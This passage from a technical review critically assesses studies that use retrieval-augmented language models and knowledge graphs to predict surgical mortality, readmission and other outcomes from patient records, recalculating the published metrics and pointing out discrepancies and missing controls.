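| XGBoost, randomized search | 35 | 26 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost, grid search | 79 | 353 | 0.30 |

With the notes alone, Llama flagged nearly half of all patients and caught 54 deaths, barely more than the roughly 47 it would have caught by flagging the same number at random. When the prompt already had examples, adding the textbook passages removed 1,532 false alarms, and Llama caught six more deaths. Raising the threshold for predicting death would, on its own, have missed more deaths, so in these runs something about the retrieval step improved Llama's ability to tell which patients would die.

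### Llama against XGBoost

The comparison with XGBoost is different. The full Llama system and the better-scoring XGBoost have almost the same F1, but a hospital would notice a large difference between them. XGBoost flagged 61 patients and missed most of the deaths, while Llama flagged 290 and missed six. Llama's 55 extra deaths caught cost 174 extra false alarms, or about three each. By the net benefit formula, Llama's list is the better one for a hospital that would act on a risk below about 24%, and XGBoost's is better above that. (Whether staff could review 290 alerts properly is a separate matter.)

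Much of this contrast comes from the choice of threshold. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.957 for Llama and describe it as comparable to those of XGBoost and random forest, another method built from decision trees. XGBoost could therefore have caught many more deaths at a lower threshold. The grid-search version caught 79 deaths, but it raised 353 false alarms, compared with Llama's 200. It is also a different model from the better-scoring XGBoost, so its results don't show how well that model would have done with 290 flags.

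Llama also had the higher AUPRC, at 0.654, but this may not mean that it ranked the highest-risk patients better. An AUPRC needs graded risk scores, and the article's main text doesn't explain how the team obtained them from Llama's replies. If the replies were only yes or no, they would give a single point on the precision-recall curve, and drawing straight lines through that point would produce an area of 0.62. Almost all of that area would lie at thresholds that Llama's replies didn't provide. XGBoost produces a probability for each patient, so its AUPRC would not be inflated in this way.

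The two models also used different data. XGBoost received coded data such as laboratory values, vital signs and the anaesthetist's fitness grade, while Llama received free-text notes. If one predicted better, the difference could be due to the data as much as the method.

The published intervals are too narrow for a sample of 96 deaths. Chen and colleagues report a 95% interval of 93.4% to 94.1% for the full system's recall. The system identified 90 of the 96 deaths, and ordinary sampling error on that count gives an interval of roughly 87% to 97%.

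### A discrepancy in the fitness grade

The team also tested whether Llama could reproduce the anaesthetist's grade of each patient's fitness on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) scale. Class I means a healthy patient, and class V means one not expected to survive without the operation. About 62% of the patients were in class II and 33% in class III.

The headline measure was micro-F1, which pools the correct and incorrect answers from all five classes before calculating F1. When each patient has exactly one grade, every wrong answer is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the correct class. If C of N answers are right, then

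micro-F1 = 2C / (2C + (N − C) + (N − C)) = C / N,

which is the accuracy. The two numbers have to be equal. In nine of the ten rows of results they agree to within 0.0001. In the row for the full Llama system, the micro-F1 is 0.8409 and the accuracy is 0.7409.

Llama's two figures, 0.8409 and 0.7409, differ by exactly 0.1, which looks like a mistyped digit. Only the higher one beats XGBoost's 0.8273. Out of 4,899 grades, XGBoost got about 4,053 correct, and Llama got either 4,120 or 3,630. The recall in the same row is also 0.7409, and recall weighted by class size must equal accuracy too, which favours the lower figure. But the micro-F1 has its own interval around 0.84, and the preprint abstract by Chen and colleagues already gave 0.8409. The PubMed entry for their paper listed no correction as of April 2026, so the claim that Llama beat XGBoost on this task is unreliable.

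Retrieval appears to have helped by either figure, since Llama scored 0.634 with examples but no passages. It did not help identify the sickest patients, those in class V. Llama with examples identified six of the 11 with or without textbook passages in the prompt, while the conventional models identified none.

In a later study from the same hospital, *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* (2026), Chen, Ruan and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same text. They again used 24,491 patients, but kept a separate test set and did not use retrieval. XGBoost, working from word frequencies, scored 0.815. Llama-3, which the team had fine-tuned on the hospital's own grades, scored 0.780. Another language model scored 0.624, apparently because it put everyone in class II. At this hospital, then, the language models had no advantage over XGBoost once XGBoost could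 also use the notes.

### Did the textbook's content do the work?

Removing the passages from a prompt removes their anaesthesia knowledge, but it also shortens the prompt and deletes a section. Any of these changes could alter the answers. Zhan and colleagues found with cancer patients that rewording a question without adding information can change the AUROC by 0.03.

Llama's performance was near random without passages or examples, which may mean that it was failing to follow the instructions rather than that it didn't know which patients were at risk. The 2026 follow-up contains some evidence of this. Untuned Llama-3 gave the correct grade only 7% of the time, far less often than if it had always answered "class II". When the team asked for explanations, the model produced template-like text in 10 of 40 cases. There is a serious possibility that almost any extra medical text would help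 such a model follow the instructions.

The missing control is a prompt with irrelevant passages. A researcher could give each patient the eight passages that the search had found for someone else, with the same length and layout, and compare the results with those from no passages and from the right ones. The textbook's content was responsible for the drop in false alarms from 1,732 to a few hundred only if the right passages produce that drop and the wrong ones don't. A stricter test would take the wrong passages from patients having the same operation, to show whether the search had to match the individual patient.

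The team's method of choosing settings also favoured Llama. It split the records into training and validation groups, with no separate test group. It tried different embedding models, passage lengths and numbers of examples, and found that nine examples gave an AUPRC of 0.6536, compared with 0.6176 for five. The final AUPRC on the validation patients is also 0.6536, so the team seems to have picked the settings on the same patients it used to report the result. It tuned the conventional models by cross-validation instead, which repeatedly holds back part of the data. Picking the best of a few dozen settings is unlikely to explain 1,500 fewer false alarms, but it could easily explain Llama's 0.02 lead in F1 over XGBoost.

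It is also unclear whether all the notes were written before surgery. Chen and colleagues state that the discharge summaries came from before the operation, but also that they excluded 93,688 of 118,274 cases because the surgery date "fell after all discharge dates". Read literally, this rule keeps only patients with a discharge on or after the day of surgery. If the prompts included summaries of the surgical stay, those summaries could have revealed the outcome.

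More likely, the article states the rule backwards and the team excluded patients with no earlier summary. That would fit the cohort, 87% of whom had already had a major operation. An obvious leak is also less likely because Llama did poorly with the notes alone and conventional models reached a comparable AUROC without the summaries. Only the dates of the notes could settle the question. Either way, the results apply to about a fifth of the hospital's surgical cases, and probably to patients the hospital already knew well.

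Larger tests of guideline or textbook retrieval would help, but some published systems have barely been tested. *RAG4Outcome* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) retrieves guidelines, outcome studies and hospital protocols to predict recovery from chronic bone infection. The planned dataset has 230 patients, but the paper reports results for eight. The inputs include follow-up notes, which may describe the recovery that the system is supposed to predict.

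### How a knowledge graph is searched

Several groups have replaced the textbook with a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are medical concepts and whose edges are relations between them. Each fact is stored as a triple, such as (pneumonia, can cause, sepsis). A text search finds passages that resemble the query, while a graph search can start from two of the patient's conditions and find what connects them, including concepts that are not in the patient's record.

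Datta, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, explain one way to do this in their account of KAMELEON, the system that trains a language model on similar visits. The steps are:

1. Combine the Unified Medical Language System, a large catalogue of medical terms and their relations, with triples that a language model extracts from research abstracts.
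2. Divide the graph into clusters of closely connected concepts with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks.
3. Have a language model write a short summary of each cluster, and embed the summaries.
4. Embed the patient's record, find the nearest summaries and add them to the prompt.

For our emergency patient, this might retrieve a summary of how pneumonia, sepsis and kidney failure are related. It still searches text by similarity, and uses the graph to choose which facts to group together.

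Jeon and colleagues follow paths through the graph instead. For each pair of consecutive visits, their software finds the shortest paths of at most three edges from a concept in the first visit to one in the second, and then joins these paths into possible histories. It scores each history p against a query q about risk:

score = α cos(q, p) + (1 − α) s(p),

where cos is the similarity of their embeddings and s is the average severity of the diagnoses on the path, scaled from 0 to 1. The team set α to 0.8. Suppose one history has a similarity of 0.6 and a severity of 0.9, while another has a similarity of 0.7 and a severity of 0.2. The scores are 0.66 and 0.60, so the more serious history ranks first even though it matches the query less closely. A second search looks for signs of recovery, replacing s with 1 − s and giving it most of the weight. Further steps remove near-duplicates before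 the histories go into the prompt.

### When the language model makes the prediction

KARE, the method that both of these systems build on, adds cluster summaries to a language model's prompt. *Reasoning-Enhanced Healthcare Predictions with Knowledge Graph Community Retrieval* (2024) introduced KARE and tested the added context on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without fine-tuning. The context helped slightly, but the predictions remained poor. On MIMIC-III, the model's sensitivity for death at the next visit rose from 6.4% to 14.2%, while its specificity stayed at about 94.5%. The sum of the two rose from 101% to 109%, compared with 100% for a model that guesses. For readmission, Claude predicted "yes" for nearly all patients without the added context and for most patients with it.

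Jeon and colleagues report much better results with GPT-4o-mini, which answers yes or no based on the paths, notes and similar patients. They give a death rate of 10.8% for MIMIC-III, or 108 deaths per 1,000 patients. Their system would catch 77 of those deaths and raise 42 false alarms. RAM-EHR, an earlier method that they reran for comparison, would catch 25 and raise 33 false alarms.

Their claimed lead over KARE is harder to interpret. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the outcome rate p, so anyone can recover p from the other three figures:

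p = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

For RAM-EHR this gives 10.8%, which matches the stated death rate, but for KARE it gives 5.5%. The KARE figures therefore seem to come from a group with about half the death rate, and F1 depends on how common the outcome is. On MIMIC-IV, where KARE's figures roughly fit the stated death rate, the lead in macro-F1 shrinks from 0.18 to 0.01.

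The ablation gives some evidence that the severity scores help. Without them, sensitivity for death on MIMIC-III fell from 0.71 to 0.50 and macro-F1 from 0.82 to 0.75. Readmission predictions hardly changed, with macro-F1 falling from 0.871 to 0.864. Severity might well matter more for predicting death than readmission. But the ablation doesn't report an AUROC, which is also a weakness of the team's test of similar patients.

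Removing the paths altogether reduced performance more, lowering macro-F1 for death to 0.63. This doesn't isolate the graph's effect either, because the paths contain the patient's own diagnoses, procedures and drugs. Deleting them removes that history from the prompt along with the medical knowledge that connects it. A fairer comparison would keep a plain list of the patient's codes and remove only the connections between them.

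### When a trained model makes the prediction

RAM-EHR (2024) retrieves documents about the medical concepts in a patient's record and has a language model summarise them. A separate predictor, trained on the summaries and the patient's visits, estimates the risk instead of the language model. In Jeon and colleagues' rerun, RAM-EHR's macro-F1 for predicting death was 0.62 on MIMIC-III and 0.82 on MIMIC-IV, below two newer methods, KARE and their own system, on both datasets. *Import What You Need* (2026), which tests a newer trained graph model called ReTA, found that RAM-EHR also scored below G-BERT, an older trained model, in AUPRC for predicting diagnoses on MIMIC-IV.

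KAMELEON also leaves the final decision to a trained classifier, which receives the language model's prediction and written reasoning alongside the patient's coded data. The readmission test covered 2,425 hospital stays, about 92 of which led to readmission within 30 days. A random forest trained on the coded data alone identified about 40 of these readmissions, with 513 false alarms. With the language model's output added, it identified about 73, with 467 false alarms, and the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

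The language model's own predictions were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.506 for readmission and 0.527 for death in hospital. The benefit came from its written reasoning. When Datta and colleagues removed the reasoning, the AUROC for readmission fell from 0.844 to 0.699, and removing the yes-or-no prediction as well lowered it only to 0.691. The reasoning probably served as a summary of the doctors' notes, which the classifier couldn't otherwise read. If so, an embedding of the notes might work just as well without the graph or the reasoning. Datta and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't remove the graph alone, so KAMELEON's gain is not evidence that medical reference knowledge improves predictions.

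Its comparison with other language models has another problem, because the scores can't all describe the same patients. The stated readmission rate in the test group is 3.8%, but the outcome rate recovered with the formula is about 14% for KAMELEON's language model alone and 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two random forests do fit the stated rate, so they are the safer comparison.

KAMELEON's best AUROC for predicting death in hospital was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the same type of classifier without the language model. Both versions used measurements from the whole admission and diagnosis codes filed after it, so neither figure measures how well the system would warn a doctor in time to act.

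### Answering medical questions and predicting outcomes

Trained graph models may make better use of this knowledge than prompts do. *Import What You Need* found that adding facts from PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph, to a language model's prompt improved its predictions, but graph-based predictors still did better. ReTA uses a language model only beforehand, to prepare descriptions of medical concepts. It predicted both death and readmission better than the strongest competing methods, with its largest AUROC margin for readmission on MIMIC-IV. The paper suggests that relations between chronic illnesses matter for readmission, whereas death depends more on how acutely ill the patient is, which the record already shows.

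An experiment from October 2026 fits that explanation and includes the kind of control the Taiwanese study lacks. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) tested PrimeKG on 1,920 questions about drugs. Adding the relevant facts improved balanced accuracy for all eight types of relation tested, by 0.06 to 0.42. Adding the same amount of incorrect graph content did not, so the improvement on these questions came from the content of the retrieved facts.

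The same graph, PrimeKG, made no difference to predictions of death in intensive care. With the patient's full data in the prompt, a language model reached an AUROC of 0.733, up from 0.570 with demographics alone. A trained graph network reached 0.804. Laboratory values contributed most to both, and removing PrimeKG changed neither score by more than the normal variation between runs. The graph records whether two drugs interact, but a patient's risk of death depends mainly on her own measurements, and retrieving the fact that a high lactate level is dangerous adds little when the model has already learned it.

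On the drug questions, the language model also followed facts from the graph as readily when other evidence contradicted them as when it supported them. A doctor who traces a prediction back to a retrieved fact therefore still has to check whether that fact is correct.

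## Can retrieval find the right evidence in a long patient record?

If a patient's risk depends mainly on her own measurements, her own record may be the most useful source to search, but it can be very long. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that nearly one in five patients arrive at the emergency department with a chart as long as *Moby Dick*, more than 200,000 words. Coded histories are long too, averaging more than 6,000 events per patient in EHRSHOT.

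The simplest way to handle a long record is to keep the latest entries and drop the rest. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping the latest 1,000 events, about a sixth of the average EHRSHOT record. In intensive care, where staff and monitors add readings all day, 1,000 events may cover only a few days. The cutoff then removes earlier admissions and visits, such as the one when a doctor first diagnosed the patient's heart failure.

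A similarity search covers the whole record, but it handles numbers badly and ignores dates, so it treats a potassium result from 2009 almost the same as one from this morning. The query is also a problem. For readmission, Cao and colleagues searched for "clinical factors and events associated with 30-day hospital readmission", but the record contains lines such as one with a date, the words "Blood Pressure" and a value of 120. No line reads like a risk factor, so the search has little to match and may well favour entries that merely mention an admission.

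### How EHR-RAG searches a record

Cao and colleagues designed EHR-RAG for long coded histories. It leaves the language model unchanged but calls it several times for each prediction.

The software searches numeric results separately. It groups them by test, so that all of a patient's creatinine results form one dated series, and embeds only the test names. A search of those names returns 30 candidates, the language model picks the ten most relevant, and the prompt includes the five latest values of each. The search therefore doesn't rely on embeddings to distinguish a creatinine of 0.9 from one of 4.0. But when staff repeat a test often, five values cover only a short period. Five blood pressures in intensive care may span an hour or two, so they can't show a change over years.

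Everything else, such as diagnoses, procedures and drugs, goes into overlapping chunks of 100 events. A similarity search returns 100 candidate chunks, which the software then re-ranks by date as well as similarity. A simple time-aware search would favour recent entries. Cao and colleagues argue that the start of a record matters too, because it may show the onset of a disease, so their time score for a chunk c is high at both ends:

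s_time(c) = max( e^(−(τ\* − τ_c) / τ_recent), e^(−(τ_c − τ_first) / τ_early) ).

Here τ_c is the date of the chunk, τ\* is the prediction time and τ_first is the date of the first entry. The other two terms set how quickly the score falls away from each end, and the team used 180 days for τ_recent and 3,650 days for τ_early. The final score combines the time score with the similarity s_sem between the chunk and the query:

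s(c) = α s_sem(c) + (1 − α) s_time(c), with α = 0.75.

Suppose our emergency patient's record began 12 years, or 4,380 days, ago. The similarities below are invented, and the other settings are the team's.

| Chunk | Similarity | Time score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis of lung disease, 30 days into the record | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Clinic visit 30 days ago | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
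| Pneumonia admission six years ago | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pneumonia admission 206 days ago | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Similarity alone would have ranked the two pneumonia admissions first. The time score moves the first diagnosis and the recent visit above them, as intended. It also ranks last winter's pneumonia below the one from six years ago, which is probably not what a doctor would want.

With these settings, the time score is lowest where the two exponentials are equal, which is τ_recent / (τ_recent + τ_early), or 4.7%, of the record's length before the prediction. In a 12-year record, that is about seven months before the prediction. The "U" is therefore a long, gentle slope with a steep rise at the end, and its lowest part covers months that matter a great deal for a patient who keeps returning to hospital. Favouring early entries also makes the search more likely to return information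 that is no longer true. Cao and colleagues report that performance was not very sensitive to these settings.

One search can easily miss evidence that its query didn't name. After each search, the language model reads the results and either replies that they are enough or writes a new query of at most 15 words about one missing aspect. The software merges the new chunks with the old ones, removes duplicates and sorts everything by date. The process runs for up to three rounds, with five chunks per round.

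EHR-RAG runs this process twice, once to find evidence that the outcome will happen and once to find evidence that it won't. The language model writes an argument for each side, under instructions to ignore the other. It then receives both arguments and all the evidence, compares them and gives its prediction. It is instructed to answer "no" if the two sides are about equally strong.

Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a 56-year-old woman who had just had surgery on a brain aneurysm. The system had to predict whether she would stay in hospital for seven days or more. For evidence of a long stay, it searched for spasm of the brain's arteries, then a build-up of fluid, then drains. For evidence of a short stay, it searched for going home without complications, discharge planning and walking unaided. It gave more weight to her quick recovery than to the difficult operation and predicted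 a short stay, and she left the next day. GPT-5 got this case wrong when it had only the latest events or only the results of a plain search. One chosen case is weak evidence, but it shows why the system also searches for evidence of a short stay, since a query about long stays will mostly return reasons to expect one.

### Results with GPT-5

The team tested EHR-RAG on four EHRSHOT tasks: predicting a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, a new diagnosis of heart attack within a year of discharge, and the severity grade (one of four) of the next anaemia-related test result. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

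| Evidence given to GPT-5 | Long stay | Readmission | Heart attack | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 events | 66.5 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 43.4 | 59.8 | 20.4 |
| Chunks drawn at random | 61.5 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| Most frequent events | 56.6 | 44.1 | 52.1 | 26.2 |
| Generic repeated search | 60.9 | 45.2 | 56.5 | 31.6 |
| EHR-RAG | 70.2 | 60.9 | 76.3 | 44.1 |

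Plain RAG did worse than using the latest events on three of the four tasks. On readmission and anaemia it also did worse than using random chunks, so for those tasks similarity to the query didn't predict which chunks would help. EHR-RAG scored highest on every task, by 3.6 to 16.5 points.

Few patients lie behind these percentages. An accuracy has to be a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of cases, and the published accuracies fit test sets of 255, 262, 241 and 442 cases, in the order of the table. For the three yes-or-no tasks, it is also possible to recover how many cases GPT-5 got right in each class. If it made E errors in total, then the number of correct answers in a class is

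F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)),

where F1 is the score for that class.

| Task | Evidence | Outcomes caught | Patients without the outcome correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | Latest events | 51 | 126 |
| | Plain RAG | 47 | 127 |
| | EHR-RAG | 48 | 141 |
| Readmission | Latest events | 35 | 87 |
| | Plain RAG | 33 | 87 |
| | EHR-RAG | 25 | 163 |
| Heart attack | Latest events | 4 | 209 |
| | Plain RAG | 4 | 213 |
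| | EHR-RAG | 11 | 213 |

On readmission, EHR-RAG had a much higher macro-F1 than GPT-5 given only the latest events, but it caught ten fewer readmissions. Its gain came from raising 76 fewer false alarms, which may have little to do with retrieval. In EHR-RAG's final prompt, Cao and colleagues told GPT-5 that readmission is uncommon and that it should answer "no" without clear, strong evidence. The prompt they print for the other methods has no field for such advice. Zhan and colleagues' cancer study showed how much wording alone can shift a model's predictions, so GPT-5 with only the latest events might have improved just as much with the same advice.

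The anaemia task has a similar problem. Its hint was to prefer the two middle grades when uncertain, and EHR-RAG's largest gains over the best competing scores were in those two grades. The long-stay task had no hint of its own, only the general instruction to answer "no" when the evidence is balanced, and EHR-RAG's gain was smallest there. Compared with using the latest events, EHR-RAG caught three fewer long stays and raised 15 fewer false alarms.

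The heart attack result is better evidence for the method. EHR-RAG caught 11 heart attacks and plain RAG caught four, with the same number of false alarms. The hint for this task was to lean towards "yes", so if the hint alone explained the improvement, false alarms should have increased too. But the 16.5-point lead in macro-F1 rests on only seven patients. The test set contained at most 22 heart attacks, because another method correctly answered "no" for 219 of the 241 cases.

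EHR-RAG may also have received more of each record. It runs two searches of three rounds each and retrieves five chunks per round, so it can return up to 30 chunks before the software removes duplicates, while plain RAG retrieved ten. Cao and colleagues describe the context budget as the same for all methods, but these settings suggest that it differed.

### Which parts of EHR-RAG helped?

The team removed one component at a time on two of the tasks. The figures are macro-F1 again.

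| Version | Long stay | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Full EHR-RAG | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| Without the number and time-aware search | 68.5 | 40.1 |
| Without repeated queries | 68.2 | 41.4 |
| Without the searches for and against | 67.6 | 38.6 |
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 20.4 |

Every removal lowered the score. On the long-stay task, though, the three removals reduced the number of correct answers by only three, five and nine out of 255, so the order of importance could be due to chance. GPT-5 could only run at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, and the published tables include no confidence intervals.

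For anaemia, removing the searches for supporting and opposing evidence reduced the number of correct answers by 45 out of 442, compared with 16 and 13 for removing the other two components. However, the hint about middle grades is in the prompt that compares the two sides. If the team removed that prompt along with the searches, some of the drop would come from losing the hint. A fair test would give every version the same final instructions.

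Cao and colleagues also compared EHR-RAG with two logistic regressions trained on increasing amounts of labelled data, from one case per class to 256 and then the full training set. One regression used counts of medical codes, and the other used features from CLMBR, a model pre-trained on hospital records. With 16 cases per class or fewer, EHR-RAG usually had the higher macro-F1. The regressions improved with more data, but the team describes EHR-RAG as comparable or better even when the regressions used the full training set.

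Macro-F1 is a poor measure for this comparison. A regression trained on equal numbers of readmitted and other patients will overestimate the risk of readmission, because far fewer than half of patients are readmitted. At the usual threshold of 0.5 it will flag too many people, however well it ranks them. A regression trained on all the data may flag almost nobody. AUROC would avoid both problems, but the main results don't include it or any measure of calibration. This is because EHR-RAG gives GPT-5's answer as a class, not a probability, so a hospital couldn't lower the threshold to catch the ten readmissions that EHR-RAG lost.

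The evidence that EHR-RAG works with language models other than GPT-5 is unreliable as printed. The team repeated the long-stay test with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model from late 2025, and with the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. All 24 figures for the two models are identical to the second decimal place. When given the latest events, both models have an accuracy of 39.22%, well below the 55% or more that predicting a short stay for everyone would achieve. Such low accuracy is more believable for Llama than for Claude, so somebody may have pasted the Llama figures into the Claude columns. Until the team corrects the table, the results support EHR-RAG with GPT-5 and perhaps one other model.

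### Retrieval against the whole record

These tests don't compare EHR-RAG with a model that reads the whole record. Cao and colleagues set a limit of 128,000 tokens, but 1,000 events in their format probably fill only about a quarter of it. By the same rough estimate, the average EHRSHOT record would need around 170,000 tokens. AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* that Gemini 1.5 already accepted a million. A model with a window of that size could read most patients' entire records, and we can't tell from these results whether EHR-RAG would do better.

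Several groups have compared retrieval with much longer prompts, but mostly for answering questions about the record. Retrieval is easier for these questions than for risk prediction because the answer, such as which antibiotics a patient has had, is usually written somewhere in the notes. To predict readmission, the search has to find evidence of risk, because the outcome hasn't been recorded.

Myers and colleagues set three such tasks, each with 200 hospital stays: list the scans a patient had, reconstruct the dates of antibiotic treatment, and name the main diagnoses. The notes for a stay averaged between 74,000 and 108,000 tokens, depending on the task. The search returned up to 60 chunks of 128 tokens each. For comparison, the team supplied the latest notes, in amounts from 3,000 to 128,000 tokens. These are the results for OpenAI's o4-mini.

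| Task and measure | Latest notes, 8,000 tokens | 60 retrieved chunks | Latest notes, up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans (F1) | 22.2 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Antibiotic dates (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Main diagnoses (F1) | 41.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |

With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, retrieval was far better than recent notes for finding scans, slightly better for antibiotics, and no better for diagnoses. This may be because of how the queries were worded. The scan query listed words that a relevant passage would contain, such as "X-ray", "CT" and "MRI", whereas the diagnosis query was only a general question about the patient's diagnoses. A query about readmission risk is even vaguer, so the diagnosis result is probably the better guide to how well retrieval would work for risk prediction.

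More text did not always help either. For antibiotic dates, o4-mini's overlap fell from 0.66 with up to 64,000 tokens to 0.61 with up to 128,000. But with only 20 chunks, the search missed relevant information for 32% of the antibiotics the team checked. For another 22%, the full notes lacked some of the information needed, most often because the patient had come from another hospital, so no search or longer prompt could supply it.

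AlMannaa and colleagues used a stronger search on questions about MIMIC patients. They ranked chunks twice, once by embedding similarity and once by shared words, and combined the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank(d)),

where the sum runs over the two rankings and k is a constant. If k is 60, a chunk that comes third in both rankings scores 0.032, and one that comes first in one and twentieth in the other scores 0.029. The method therefore favours chunks on which the two searches agree. Another model then re-ranked the results, and the software put the chosen chunks in date order.

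Qwen2.5-32B was tested on questions that drew on several discharge summaries, with records above 8,000 tokens. It scored 62.5 for correctness with the whole record and 73.5 with the best of six retrieval settings. The same model graded the answers. Five of the six settings beat the whole record, but their scores ranged from 60.4 to 73.5, so part of the best setting's advantage comes from choosing it after seeing the results. When given only the summaries known to contain the answer, the model scored 74.2, which suggests that its main difficulty with the full record was finding the right passages. Performance on these questions also fell as records grew longer.

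Retrieval was less successful with questions about change over time. The team put 41 questions in this category. Using the whole record gave the better answer to 22 of them, and retrieval to 15. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because a search that returns separate fragments can easily miss the middle of a trend. This matters for prediction because a creatinine level that has doubled in a week means something very different from one that has been high for years.

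In newer comparisons, whether retrieval beats the full text depends on the model. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tests reasoning over dialogues that its developers built from patient records. On one 889-question task, Claude Sonnet scored 0.474 with the full text and 0.432 with retrieval, while the smaller Claude Haiku did better with retrieval, scoring 0.427 compared with 0.349 with the full text. On a 600-question task, DeepSeek scored 0.938 with the full text and 0.831 with retrieval. Sonnet also did better with the full text on this task, and Haiku scored the same either way. A hospital choosing between the two approaches would need to test both on the model it plans to use, and again when it changes models.

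Putting the whole record in the prompt can be very accurate for records of moderate length. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. Given the complete record and no search, Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% correctly. Its accuracy was 96.4% for the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% for the longest, while the accuracy of one small reasoning model fell from 61.3% to 40.6%. The quarters contained different patients and mixes of questions, so length may not be the whole cause. The longest record had fewer than 27,000 tokens, about a third of the length of the average stay in two of Myers and colleagues' tasks. Even with records of this length, 2.9% of the best model's answers contained clinically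 significant errors.

### A trained model with its own search

The closest thing to a fair test on prediction comes from a system that doesn't use a language model. For some years, researchers have trained models on sequences of medical codes, much as language models train on words. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2025) point out that these models typically read fewer than 1,000 tokens at a time, although a full record can contain tens of thousands of events. A language model with a short prompt has the same problem, and a developer can address it by either lengthening the input or adding a search.

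Shurrab, Al-Omari and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RAGp*, added a search. Despite the similar name, EHR-RAGp has little in common with EHR-RAG. It learns from labelled hospital stays, needs training for each outcome, and produces a probability. It works like this:

1. Turn each event into a vector that combines its medical code, value, time, visit number, place of care and type. Numbers and dates therefore have their own part in the calculation.
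2. Take up to 1,024 of the latest events before the prediction time as the query, and divide everything earlier into chunks.
3. Retrieve the 24 chunks whose embeddings are most similar to the query.
4. Compare the query and each chunk with a set of learned patterns, which the team calls prototypes, and give more weight to chunks that match the same patterns as the query.
5. Pass the query and the weighted chunks through a small network that outputs the risk.

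In step 4, the model describes the query by a set of probabilities π_q over the prototypes, and each chunk i by a set π_i. It then calculates the mismatch

a_i = −Σ π_q(l) log π_i(l),

summed over the prototypes l, and gives each chunk a weight proportional to e^(−a_i / T), where T is a constant. Suppose there are only two prototypes, the query's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and T is 0.2. A chunk with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a mismatch of 0.36, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 has a mismatch of 0.55. If these were the only two chunks, the first would get 72% of the weight. Plain similarity search decides only which chunks to include, whereas this step can learn from past outcomes which of them deserve attention.

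Shurrab and colleagues trained and tested the model on intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, with 12,363 stays in the test set. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the AUPRC.

| Model | Return to intensive care, 30 days | Death in hospital | Stay of 7 days or more | Death within a year of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of encoder, no search | 0.739 / 0.142 | 0.935 / 0.701 | 0.872 / 0.568 | 0.798 / 0.364 |
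| ModernBERT, longer input | 0.740 / 0.137 | 0.937 / 0.713 | 0.869 / 0.597 | 0.807 / 0.370 |
| Plain search | 0.742 / 0.146 | 0.939 / 0.710 | 0.879 / 0.618 | 0.814 / 0.381 |
| EHR-RAGp | 0.747 / 0.156 | 0.940 / 0.716 | 0.885 / 0.628 | 0.821 / 0.396 |

Adding a plain search improved the AUROC on every task, by 0.003 to 0.016, and did at least as well as lengthening the input on nearly every measure. The gain was largest for death within a year, where the 95% intervals of EHR-RAGp and the encoder without a search don't overlap. There was almost no gain for death in hospital. This difference is plausible because old illnesses probably affect survival over the coming year more than over the next few days in intensive care, where the latest measurements already show how sick the patient is.

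The prototypes added less, between 0.001 and 0.007. Shurrab and colleagues tried four ways of dividing the history into chunks, and their main result for each task uses the one that scored best. For death within a year, the four ranged from 0.807 to 0.821, a wider gap than that between EHR-RAGp and plain search. How the software divides the record may therefore matter as much as how it weighs the chunks. Retrieval can also fail badly. REMed, an earlier model that retrieves single events instead of chunks, scored 0.535 for return to intensive care, far below the models with no search.

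The team also gave the same kind of data to four small language models without training them, and the models did much worse on all four tasks. They had between four and seven billion parameters, so these results don't show how well GPT-5 or its successors would do.

MIMIC-IV is also an undemanding test of retrieval from long records. EHRSHOT has about 95 times as many encounters per patient, by Cao and colleagues' count. Shurrab and colleagues tested EHR-RAGp only on MIMIC-IV, while Cao and colleagues used only EHRSHOT. The gains from EHR-RAGp are measured more carefully than those Cao and colleagues report, but on records where a search has less to find.

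## What happens when the retrieved record is stale, incomplete or misleading?

A retrieved passage can match the query closely and still mislead the model. Test results go out of date, doctors paste old text into new notes, and one entry may contradict another. These faults can raise or lower a risk estimate, as some invented entries for our emergency patient show.

| Fault | Example | Likely effect on her estimated risk |
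|---|---|---|
| Old value treated as current | A normal kidney result from eight months ago | Too low |
| Stopped drug treated as current | A blood thinner that her doctor stopped in spring | Too high for bleeding, too low for clots |
| Text copied from an earlier note | "Breathing improving", written on Monday and pasted on Wednesday | Stuck at Monday's level |
| Resolved diagnosis still listed | Last year's pneumonia | Too high |
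| Missing result read as normal | No lactate result in the prompt | Too low |
| Conflicting entries | "No heart failure" in a note, heart failure on the problem list | Depends on which entry the model follows |

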